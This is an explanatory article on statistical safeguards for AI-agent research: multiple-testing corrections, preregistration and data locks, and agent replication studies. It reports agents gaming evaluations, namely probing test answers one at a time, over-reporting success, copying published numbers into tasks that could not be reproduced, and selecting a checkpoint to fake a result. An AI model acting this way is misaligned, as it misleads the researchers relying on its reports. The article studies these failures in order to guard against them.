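The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, n. For 100 tests, a result must have a p-value below 0.0005 instead of 0.05. With seed noise of 0.5 points, a single run then needs a gain of 1.65 points instead of 0.82, so the typical best of 100 useless runs no longer qualifies. Holm's correction is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/n, the next smallest with 0.05/(n − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

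Correcting for multiple tests makes real effects harder to detect, but an agent can make up for much of the loss because each run costs little. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect, an agent testing 1,000 methods needs about 3.6 times as many repeats of each method as it would if it tested only one. Few psychologists could have recruited 3.6 times as many participants. The agent can also avoid most of these repeats by rerunning only the leading methods with new seeds.

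Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, imagines a system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. At the usual threshold, about 100 would look significant even if all were false. In searches this large, a few false positives may be acceptable if most of the reported findings are true, so researchers can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, requires all the p-values before any result can be declared significant, but an agent usually has to decide which result to build on before it has finished the other tests.

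Sargsyan therefore uses an online method called LORD, which gives the system a budget of false-positive risk. Each test uses some of the budget, and each discovery adds to it. The significance threshold falls when discoveries are rare. In one illustration, a p-value of 0.048 fails because the threshold at that point is 0.0025. The software cannot run a test without deducting from the budget. In simulations with 2,000 hypotheses, 41% of the discoveries were false without a correction and about 1% with LORD. The target was 5%, so LORD was stricter than necessary, which would make it miss some real effects.

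A simple instruction can also make agents more cautious, perhaps too cautious. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave agents simulated financial returns and asked whether they could build a forecast that beat the historical average. In 110 samples with nothing to find, four agents reported success 16% to 44% of the time. A conventional test with Holm's correction gave a false positive in 8% of the same samples. Liu then told three of the agents to report success only if the result was significant at the 5% level after accounting for everything they had tried.

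| Agent | False positives, before → after | Real signals detected, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% |

The two GPT agents missed more signals than a correction requires. A conventional test strict enough to give only 1% false positives would have detected about 25% of the signals. The instruction gave a threshold but no method, so each agent had to decide how to account for its own search. It would be safer for the surrounding software to count the runs and apply a fixed correction.

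This requires software that counts the comparisons an agent makes. Ding and colleagues warn that a typical agent pipeline does not record the ones the agent discarded.

### When each run depends on the last

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections remain valid when tests are dependent, as long as each p-value is valid on its own. They are too strict when many runs are near-duplicates, because 100 versions of one method provide fewer than 100 independent chances of a false positive. Adaptive choice is a greater problem, because when an agent looks at a score, changes its method and tries again on the same test data, the later p-values are no longer valid.

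If an agent knows none of the answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and submits 1,001 independent sets of guesses, its best set will score about 55%. If it instead submits one set, then changes one answer at a time and checks whether the score rises or falls, it will know every answer after 1,001 submissions. A correction based on the number of runs would be the same in both cases, so it would treat a perfect score in the second case as overwhelming evidence of skill. Some of Anthropic's agents used this method in the April study, on the five test questions they were least certain about.

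Online methods do not automatically solve this. *e-GAI* (2025) points out that their usual guarantees require p-values that are independent or related in a particular positive way, which is rarely true in practice. It uses e-values instead. An e-value works like the payout from a one-unit bet against the hypothesis of no effect. If there is no effect, the expected payout is at most 1, so the probability of a payout of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) notes that e-values suit experiments in which earlier results determine what data to collect next. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses them for an AI evaluator that chooses its own tests, and says that work on AI scientists has not offered comparable guarantees.

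Even an e-value is valid only if the agent has not already used the data to choose what to bet on. Hu and Tang tried a betting test of this kind and found that their loops violated its conditions, because the loops picked the best of four candidates before testing and reused the same questions. None of the stricter acceptance rules they tried did better over a whole run than keeping whatever scored higher.

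Fresh data avoid most of these difficulties. If the agent settles on one method, however it found it, and someone then tests that method once on data that played no part in the search, the result needs no correction for the search. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents had 12 hours to improve a model in an environment that did not contain the test data. Only the operator could run the final test, after the agents had finished. A small fresh test is still imprecise. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but single estimates were off by about 6 points.

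When the noise comes from random seeds, rerunning an experiment on a new seed can partly replace testing on fresh data. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first measures seed noise, then reruns its best result on new seeds and accepts an improvement only if it is at least twice the noise. *AutoScientists* (2026) requires a second run only for improvements smaller than that and accepts larger ones at once. Against a fixed baseline, about two in every 100 runs with no real improvement would reach this threshold by luck, so a long search would still accept some of them.

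Rerunning an experiment with new seeds cannot reveal that a method works only because of some peculiarity of the dataset. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that analysis that takes little effort will produce many plausible positive results, and that agents should design experiments that could refute their hypotheses. The transfer tests in the two Anthropic studies were a step toward this.

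### Null results by the thousand

A journal for null results makes sense when each result took months of work on a question somebody considered worth asking. The August study produced 1,601 methods, and a paper on each unsuccessful one would be useless to human readers. An agent can also invent hypotheses that nobody had reason to believe, so readers learn less from a null result than they would if a scientist had thought the idea worth a year of work.

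The same results can be valuable in a searchable database. Wen and colleagues suggest that complete logs of failures would save later researchers from repeating them. Chen and colleagues have a little evidence that sharing helps. When they removed the forum where agents could read about each other's good and bad results, the proportion of the gap closed on flattery fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They ran each condition only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

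Funnel plots lose most of their value when applied to agent research. They plot each study's effect against its precision to help analysts look for missing studies. Small studies should scatter widely and evenly around the average, so a gap on one side suggests that some null results are missing. Cochrane, which sets standards for medical reviews, warns that the method needs enough studies and that a lopsided plot can have other causes. Runs in one agent project often use the same test set and have much the same precision, so they would form a flat line instead of a funnel. Trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies to even out the plot, already performs poorly on human research. Nelson and colleagues describe a case where the true effect is zero, selective reporting raises the estimate to 0.72, and trim-and-fill lowers it only to 0.66.

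Nelson and colleagues prefer the p-curve, which uses only the significant p-values. If there is no effect, values between 0.04 and 0.05 should be as common as values below 0.01, whereas a real effect should produce mostly very small values. They warn that the method fails when researchers search for p-values well below 0.05, and an agent that can easily run many experiments can find such values without aiming for them. If every paper in a literature reported the best of 100 independent null runs, about 64% of the significant p-values would be below 0.01, compared with the 20% expected when there is no effect. The p-curve would then make pure noise look like a solid finding. Ten such papers would also pass Rosenthal's test, with a fail-safe N of about 220 against a tolerance of 60, even though 990 runs went unreported.

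Reporting every run, by contrast, becomes more practical. Scargle concluded that analysts can trust a combined result only if they know it includes every study, and considered such certainty virtually impossible in a survey of the literature. A complete run log could provide that certainty for a single agent project. The paper needs only the number of runs, the spread of their scores and the rule used to select the reported run, as long as the full list is available in machine-readable form.

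Analysts would then have to decide how much weight to give each run. In the ten-study example, 138 null results were enough to cancel the published finding, and an agent could now produce that many in a day. If those runs tested the question poorly and a meta-analysis gave each one the same weight as an original study, they could hide a real effect. Weighting by precision would help only if the quick runs looked imprecise, so analysts would also need to group runs from the same project and exclude those that could not have detected the effect.

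## Preregistration when an experiment can be rerun in minutes

Preregistration aims to prevent selection, whereas statistical corrections deal with it afterward. When human researchers preregister a study, the date on the plan is convincing because the data usually don't exist yet. A psychologist who has yet to recruit 200 participants cannot know which of five outcomes will reach significance, so naming one in advance is a real commitment.

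### What registration did for human research

The clearest difference comes from registered reports, which journals accept on the plan alone. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

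Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 published later had been registered, and only 2 (8%) found one. But some other cardiovascular measure improved significantly in 12 of those 25, so investigators could have reported a success in nearly half the trials if they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline, since much else changed around 2000. For example, ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

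Preregistration without a promise of publication has a weaker record. When researchers matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones, positive results were about equally common in both groups (69% and 68%).

One possible reason is that people often depart from their plans and seldom say so. *Comparing dream to reality* found that 25 of 27 early preregistered studies had deviated from their plans, and only one disclosed every deviation. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* (2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles and found that 52% of the studies omitted a planned hypothesis and 57% added a new one. The added hypotheses were not clearly more likely to be significant, so carelessness may explain much of the discrepancy.

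Registered studies can also go unreported. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes a search for registered studies of electrical activity in the brain. Of 385 studies, 92 had led to published papers, and 15 of those had followed their plans fully. Some of the remaining 293 may still be published, but the register at least makes it possible to count them.

### What the date no longer proves

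The agent that studies repeated passages has the training text, the code and the test questions on disk before it plans anything. It could run the experiment, see which measure of accuracy improved, file a plan that predicts this improvement, and run the experiment again. The plan would predate the reported run, and the report would follow the plan exactly. A human researcher could do the same with an existing dataset, but secretly running a new survey beforehand would cost as much as the survey itself.

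A short gap between plan and run is not evidence of cheating. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), researchers committed the rules for one series of tests 18 seconds before launching the main run. The result file records which version of the rules the run used. This is good evidence that the rules came before that run, but it doesn't rule out an earlier, unrecorded run.

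*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) makes the same point about studies that use AI agents as subjects. To show how much room there is for selection, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction across 2,430 versions of the experiment, which differed in the model, the wording and other defensible choices.

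Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that it becomes more necessary, because cost no longer limits how many variations researchers can try. Vaccaro is right about the need, but a registration date is also less informative when researchers can easily run the experiment before registering it. Vaccaro therefore asks them to report on the registration form how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Human researchers have to report this honestly, but an agent's run log could supply the numbers automatically, provided the trial runs took place in the logged system.

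Agents can also file plans in bulk. Suppose an operator registers 1,000 plans, each for a different effect that doesn't exist, and tests each at the 5% level. About 50 tests will be significant by chance. The operator can publish those 50, each with a plan that the agent filed in advance and followed exactly. That leaves about nineteen hidden failures for every published success, as in Rosenthal's worst case, and a reader of any one paper would find nothing wrong with it.

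### Withholding the data until the plan is filed

An agent can read only the files its software allows, so the software can lock the outcome data until a plan exists. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies the idea to the people supervising an AI system for social science. They cannot see any estimates before choosing the research question, or the final estimates before approving the method.

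Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, built a detailed procedure of this kind for research on brain scans. It works as follows.

1. A language model turns the research question into a machine-readable plan. The plan names the effect, its expected direction, the variables to adjust for, the groups of participants, the number of tests and the thresholds for success. One example predicts that the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is smaller in people with dementia than in healthy people. This step prevents the agent from choosing the outcome later. It doesn't prevent the agent from predicting something it already knows, and researchers have published on these scan collections for years.
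2. Before anything reads the outcome data, the software locks the plan and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Nobody can then edit the plan unnoticed. But a hash on the operator's own computer does not prove when someone wrote the plan, or that nobody looked at the data in another session.
3. Fixed programs carry out the analysis. The language model receives the results only to describe them, and a check discards any number in its draft that differs from the record. This prevents the agent from adjusting the analysis until it works, but it does not correct a plan that was poor to begin with.
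4. The software counts the tests. It takes the largest of the number declared in the plan, the number in the agent's history and the number actually fitted. If the plan declares one test and the history contains 40, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for a single-region result to 0.00125. A claim with an unknown search history fails. Tests that someone ran outside the recorded history still go uncounted.
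5. Further checks look for differences between scanners or sites that could explain the result, for samples that are too small, and for results that depend on one particular analysis. The effect must also recur in a separate group of participants. These checks catch many flukes, but they can detect a confounding factor only if someone measured it.
6. If a claim fails, the model can propose up to five revised plans in each of three rounds. It cannot change the question, the predicted direction or the thresholds, and each new hypothesis adds to the count of tests. The software tests the surviving plans on participants whose data it has kept back until then. This shows which revisions merely fitted the earlier data, but it works only once.

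Wei and colleagues tested the procedure on 150 claims with deliberate flaws, such as a comparison in which most patients came from one scanning site and most healthy people from another. It accepted at most 3% of them, and none when it applied every check. Four other methods, including language models acting as judges, accepted between 23% and 38%. The near-zero rate is less impressive because the checks were designed to find these kinds of flaw.

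When tested on real claims with every check applied, the procedure rejected 59% of those that published research supports. Of the rejected claims, 87% had failed to recur in the second group of participants. Either the procedure is too strict for datasets of this size, or the published research is too positive. The data kept back for step 6 proved necessary, because only 17% of the revised claims that passed every check and were then tested on that data held up.

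### Locks that fail, and a check against the log

Researchers have also begun to use software to enforce their own plans. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the command that starts an experiment will not run if the protocol differs by even one byte from the committed version. The researchers log every deviation in a file that they can add to but not rewrite. After repeated failures in one part of the study, they committed to recording that part as missing if the fifth attempt failed. It did, and they recorded the part as missing.

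Other locks had gaps. The main run in *SlowLab* (2026) would not start unless 167 files matched their recorded hashes, but those files did not include the preregistration documents, whose hashes the researchers recorded afterwards. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), the researchers planned to keep all results hidden until sixty training runs had finished, but the software scored each run as it ended. They had therefore seen outcomes before they corrected a number in one of the registered files. They disclosed this and reported no change to the scientific protocol, but readers have to take their word that the results had no influence.

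It also matters who keeps the plan, because an operator with the only copy could prepare several plans and later produce the one that fits the results. *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) calls its own frozen files a "local prospective lock" and reserves "preregistration" for public records held by a third party.

Once a plan is safely filed, software can compare it with the run log line by line. This is difficult with human studies, and *Comparing dream to reality* notes that even with the plan in hand it was hard to tell what the researchers had decided in advance. For the agent studying repeated passages, an automatic comparison might produce entries like these invented ones:

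| The plan | The run log | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Average the accuracy over three random seeds | Twelve finished runs with different seeds | Nine runs are missing from the report |
| Use the test questions only after filing | The agent opened the test file 40 minutes before filing | The agent may have known the result |
| Train both models for 10,000 steps | The comparison model stopped at 6,000 | The comparison favours the new method |

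The second entry restores much of the value that the plan's date loses when reruns are quick, because a complete log shows when the agent first had access to the data. The surrounding software should require the plan and store it, since most agents in *Into the Unknown* kept inadequate records when record-keeping was left to them.

### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

Some research uses a language model as a measuring instrument, for instance to sort thousands of documents into categories. A researcher or an agent can reword the instructions until the model's answers support the desired conclusion. Holding back the documents is not enough to prevent this if the researcher or agent can keep querying the model.

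Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a model that no one can use yet. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers the exact instructions, settings and analysis, and the rules for which future models are eligible. The study that counts uses the first eligible model released after registration. The rules must be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model qualifies, and must state what happens if that model gives too many unusable answers.

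The researchers tested this on two tasks where there was no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the researchers presumed that none were. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which day in each pair had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. The researchers tested 20 models from four companies and 11 combinations of instructions and settings. They counted a combination as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. They then checked whether the same combination also succeeded on the next model released.

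| Task | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |

Most of these comparisons used models that already existed, but the researchers also registered their own study on 25 March 2026. xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Six of seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. In simulations where researchers registered whichever combination had worked best so far, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks. In the diary task, the protocol detected real effects about as often as repeating the measurement on the same model did.

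The 53% threshold makes the diary result hard to interpret. Choosing between the days by coin toss would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. Of the 184 usable results for this task, 44 (24%) reached the threshold. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the next, about 76% of hacks would fail to carry over, close to the observed 72.7%. This supports the idea that searching on today's model gives little advantage on tomorrow's. But many of these hacks may have been chance results, so the experiment is weaker evidence about instructions that push every model in the same direction. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional test at the 5% level would require 59%, which only two of the 184 results reached.

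Waiting for a newer model without registering would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 combinations, and an agent could try many more combinations. The median wait for an eligible model was about ten days, which is short for a person, but an agent could complete more than a thousand ten-minute runs in that time.

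The method does not solve the problem of mass filing either. If each registered hack has a 27% chance of working on the next model, and the chances are independent, filing ten gives about a 96% chance that at least one will work. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted, a registration website, blocks near-duplicate plans, but an agent could get around this by rewording its plans. They also note that OSF, another registration website, makes plans public after a set period. This is more useful because it lets readers find the plans that failed.

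### A public register of machine hypotheses

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose a central public register of all AI-generated hypotheses. The agent's software would file each hypothesis automatically, in a machine-readable form, before any simulation or laboratory test. Registration takes people extra work, which has slowed its adoption outside medicine, but an agent needs only one more command. Anyone who avoided the register would be doing so deliberately. Developers could also train later models on the hypotheses that failed, which are mostly missing from the literature that models learn from now.

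Such a register would soon be too large for anyone to read. Vaccaro puts the number of public registrations on OSF at over 100,000, and a hundred agents with ten-minute runs could add that many in a week. The register would be useful mainly for counting plans and successes. If readers could look up both numbers for each operator on a given question, an operator with 50 successes from 1,000 plans would have disclosed that chance alone could explain them at a 5% significance threshold.

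*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that counts every attempt. An operator registers the task and the analysis before the run, and an independent authority keeps the test data. Each audit uses up part of a preset allowance for false positives once it starts, even if nobody finishes it. With a Bonferroni correction, an operator with 1,000 plans would need a p-value below 0.00005 for each, so filing more plans would bring no advantage. So far, the researchers have conducted all the audits themselves, without an independent authority, and have issued no formal certificates.

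Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that it would also be hard to get everyone to agree on a register and use it. Operators could still test ideas privately and register only those that worked, unless someone else controlled the data. Honest agents might also file very similar plans. When Bisht and colleagues asked models for new hypotheses based on materials-science papers, ten hypotheses from ten different models had about as much variety as 3.6 completely distinct ones, compared with 2.9 for ten from a single model. A rule against near-duplicates could therefore block independent work, so it would be better to group similar plans and count them together.

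### What happens to exploration

Researchers often worry that a fixed plan will stop them from following up surprises. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 54% of the psychologists who had never preregistered a study were concerned about losing flexibility. Vaccaro answers that people may explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory and confirm them in a separate registered study. That second study could take a human team another year. An agent can explore one part of the data and test its best idea on the rest within a day, although setting data aside is a drawback when there is little of it.

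Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, gives an example from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Agents looked for better ways to combine professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. They could edit only one file, a locked program scored each version on data up to 2016, and a log recorded every attempt. Three searches produced 661 experiments. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, then scored the winner of each search once. In the table, a value below 1 means a smaller error than that of a simple average of the forecasts.

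| Search | Error on the data used in the search | Error on the later data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

All three advantages shrank and one disappeared. The later data cover only 36 quarters, too few to show that even the second method is reliably better than the average.

The agents were instructed to improve one method and not to combine it with others. The second search moved well away from that method and produced the best result, while the third stayed closest to it and failed on the later data. Holding the agents strictly to the original plan might have prevented the best result. Specifying only the final test in advance left them free to explore, and the log shows where they departed from their instructions.

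Shin warns that the later data may have been absent from the agents' files but not from the model's training text, which could include growth figures and commentary from those years. Testing on future quarters would remove this doubt, but collecting enough of them would take years.

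## Who can replicate an agent's result

Human science relies on other laboratories to catch selectively reported results, but it is less clear who will check agents' reports. Reproduction, which means rerunning the original code on the original data, can reveal a bug or an invented number, but exposing a lucky run requires replication with new data or a new implementation.

### Why replicators may be scarce

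Checking an agent's result takes expert time. For *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) had experts rebuild a key experiment from each of 93 published papers to test agents on the same work. Building and validating the tasks took more than 1,000 hours of doctoral-level work, or roughly ten hours per paper. At that rate, one full-time expert could check about 200 reports a year. Agents spent longer on each submission to *Into the Unknown*, about 14 hours on average, but an operator who can start a hundred agents in an afternoon cannot hire a hundred experts to check their results.

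Well-documented replications are rare even for human research. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) drew on a large US government programme that tried to replicate published social-science findings. Only 39 of the programme's replications had a single clear test and complete enough records to use.

Some experiments also cost more than an outsider can spend. Each agent in InnovationEval had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) prices an hour on an H100, a high-end processor, at $2. At that rate, repeating one such project would cost about $6,000, plus the cost of the language model. Outsiders can't repeat some other experiments whatever their budget. Anthropic tested a new training method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, and nobody outside the company can repeat that test. Companies also withdraw models, and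 Luo and colleagues had to replace one partway through their study.

Finally, few people gain anything by checking a routine report. A psychologist may build a reputation by overturning a rival's famous finding, but an agent's claim that some adjustment improves accuracy by half a point has no famous author and no rival. Conferences can provide some of this incentive. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces that reproducibility is now an official track at the conference. The track accepts papers whether or not they confirm the original result, and welcomes work done with AI.

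### 2,226 papers in 19 days

A 2026 public event showed how much checking people can do with agents' help. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, invited volunteers to use coding agents to check papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers in 19 days and published 6,816 logs of their attempts. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers. Volunteers fully reproduced 266 papers (12%), and 23% had at least one claim that someone falsified or contested.

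The organisers called all of the volunteers' attempts reproductions, but Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for participating agents, notes that many AI papers come without code. Volunteers who wrote their own code were attempting replications, so the totals include both reproductions and replications.

The event is strong evidence that labour is no longer the main obstacle, at least in machine learning. But the papers came from a prestigious conference, so checking them was more rewarding than checking one of the many reports an agent can produce in a week. Hugging Face offered the first 750 applicants $20 of computing credit each, enough for about ten hours at the H100 price above, which limited many volunteers to small experiments.

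Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Someone who read only one team's log for such a paper would have seen a verdict that another team disputed. Replicators can have a file drawer too, because volunteers published their own logs and may not have reported attempts they abandoned. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers instructed the automated judge not to rely on an agent's assessment of its own work, and rechecked every claimed falsification.

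### Agents that rerun the original code

Agents are already good at reproduction. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data and code from 54 papers, without titles or authors' names. The agents had to run the code and complete 221 tasks, such as finding the size of a particular coefficient. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and every task right for 78.0% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 62.1% and 35.8% on the same measures, partly because it often could not get old code to run.

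The researchers kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs. The scores therefore measure the agents' skill, not how much of social science is reproducible.

Another ten of the 221 tasks involved results that could not be reproduced because data or code were missing, and the right response was to say so. The researchers compared three conditions. Agents had only the data and code in the first, and were also given the published paper in the second. The third added a prompt that invited them to try other defensible analyses and select the results closest to the published ones.

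| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, all tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Data, code and paper | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
| Data, code, paper and confirming prompt | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

The prompt seems to have misled Codex, but Claude Code did no better on the impossible tasks when it had the paper and an ordinary prompt. Claude Code's 63.3% and 70.0% differ by only two answers, because there were ten tasks with three runs each. Under the confirming prompt, both agents filled the gaps with numbers from the paper. Such copying could also explain some of the improvement on ordinary tasks, although Alizadeh and colleagues attribute much of Codex's gain to persistence. Codex failed to produce an answer on 17.8% of tasks in the first condition and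 on 0.5% in the third.

An agent that checks a result should therefore work without seeing it. This is easy to arrange for software, whereas most human replicators know the published result before they begin. Removing the authors' names and the paper's title also helps. On an older set of social-science tasks, both agents scored 100% when they could see each paper's authors and title, but without them Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%.

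### Agents that rebuild the experiment

Replication is much harder for agents than reproduction. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) moved gradually from reproduction to replication by deleting more and more functions from the code of four papers and asking agents to rewrite them. The best model at the time passed 36.5% of the tests with one function missing and 9.6% with two. With five missing, most models passed almost none.

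Salunkhe and colleagues grouped 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 by what their authors had released and asked agents to obtain one central result from each. They mostly used models that anyone can download, which are weaker than the best commercial ones. Wu and colleagues tested stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, on simulations in fields such as antenna design, photonics and chemistry. They counted a replication as complete if it earned more than 90% of the available marks.

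| Study | What the agent received | Kind of check | Papers on which the best agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Data and code | Reproduction | 78% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Data, code and trained model | Reproduction | 41% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Data and code, but no trained model | Reproduction | 27% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Paper and public data, but no code | Replication | 15% |
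| Wu and colleagues | Paper and simulation software | Replication | 14% |

The studies differ in their models, subjects and marking, so only the broad pattern is reliable. People also find replication hard, though apparently less so than agents do. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a human effort that replicated 162 of 255 machine-learning papers (64%) without using the authors' code.

Failed attempts in *RECLAIM* used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so more computing would not have made most of them succeed. The agents' most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a workflow that might help, because it divides a paper into separate targets and makes the agent record evidence for each. In *PAPERBENCHX*, agents often built and ran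 a plausible simulation but failed to get results that supported the paper's claim. Of the 93 tasks, 71 were not completed by any agent.

Papers also leave out details. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) found that 11 of 13 astronomy papers were ambiguous enough that the work could be carried out in more than one way. An agent's code and logs could resolve such ambiguities, but a replicator who worked from the paper alone might test something different from what the first agent tested. This risk is real, since the papers in *Into the Unknown* often did not match their own code.

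These success rates may rise quickly. In 2024, the best agent scored 19% on the hardest level of CORE-Bench, a test of reproduction. Salunkhe and colleagues now describe the benchmark as effectively saturated.

Until they rise, an agent's failure to replicate a result is weak evidence against it. Suppose that half of all reports are sound, and that a replicating agent confirms 14% of the sound ones and none of the others. After a failed attempt, the chance that a report is sound drops only to 46%. If the agent could confirm 80% of sound reports, a failure would lower the chance to 17%. In *PAPERBENCHX*, experts had already made every experiment work, so the agents were at fault when they failed. When an agent fails to replicate a new report, nobody knows whether the agent made a mistake or the result is wrong.

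### Replicating with new data

*ReplicatorBench* tested whether agents could judge published claims using new data. Human teams had already repeated the 39 studies behind the claims and confirmed 20 of them. An agent running on GPT-5 matched the human verdict in 77% of cases, compared with 51% for an agent that judged every claim confirmed.

In that test, however, the agents received the new data and the human replicators' code, so they were largely reproducing someone else's replication. They agreed with the human verdicts less often when they had to write the code themselves. For the 19 studies whose new data were available online, GPT-5 found everything it needed in only 16%. Another 19 were experiments, for which the human teams had to collect data from new participants. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may search better, but better search would not supply the new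 data that replicating an experiment requires.

### An agent trained to replicate

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained an agent called Faraday specifically to replicate research. Faraday is a fairly small model that directs a much larger coding agent, Codex running on GPT-5.5. Each task removes one figure from a well-known paper and gives the agent an hour and a fraction of a graphics processor to redo the experiment behind it, often on a smaller scale. An automated judge scores the attempt, and training rewards Faraday for higher scores.

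Faraday trained on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers. It beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of tasks of this kind. It also beat both models on 60% of 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, which it had not trained on. On those 68 tasks, its average lead was a modest 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5.

A replicator can also report selectively. In one case, the task was to train a network to produce a precisely timed signal, and training at first failed. Faraday's coding tool tried to set up the network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. When GPT-5.5 attempted the task without Faraday, it steered the network towards the desired behaviour and then picked a saved version that happened to show it, a result that a reader would have taken for independent confirmation.

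The scores depend heavily on the judge, which also runs on GPT-5.5. Falck and colleagues compared its rankings with those of human experts on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Agreement was 0.19 between the judge and the experts and 0.30 between pairs of experts, though the researchers had chosen tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed. In a separate study of 41 cases that the judge had already scored strongly in Faraday's favour, experts preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29.

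A more serious concern is that the judge would probably mark down an agent for correctly finding that a famous result is wrong. The judge has access to the original figure, and two of its five criteria are resemblance to that figure and support for the paper's claim, even though the others include faithful implementation and scientific integrity. An agent meant to catch selective reporting should also train on results known to be false, so that it can earn a high score by rejecting them.

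### What a hundred copies are worth

An operator could run a hundred replicating agents, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. A standard formula estimates how much this matters. Let r be the correlation between two checkers' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. If all m checkers are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average error is (1 + (m − 1)r)/m times that of a single checker. For k independent checkers, it would be 1/k. Setting the two equal gives

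k = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For example, a hundred checkers with r = 0.5 are worth 100/50.5, or about two independent ones. Adding more cannot raise the value above 1/r, which is two here.

Researchers have measured such correlations on several tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had them decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested them on making rough estimates of unknown quantities.

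| Checkers | Number | Average correlation | Worth in independent checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
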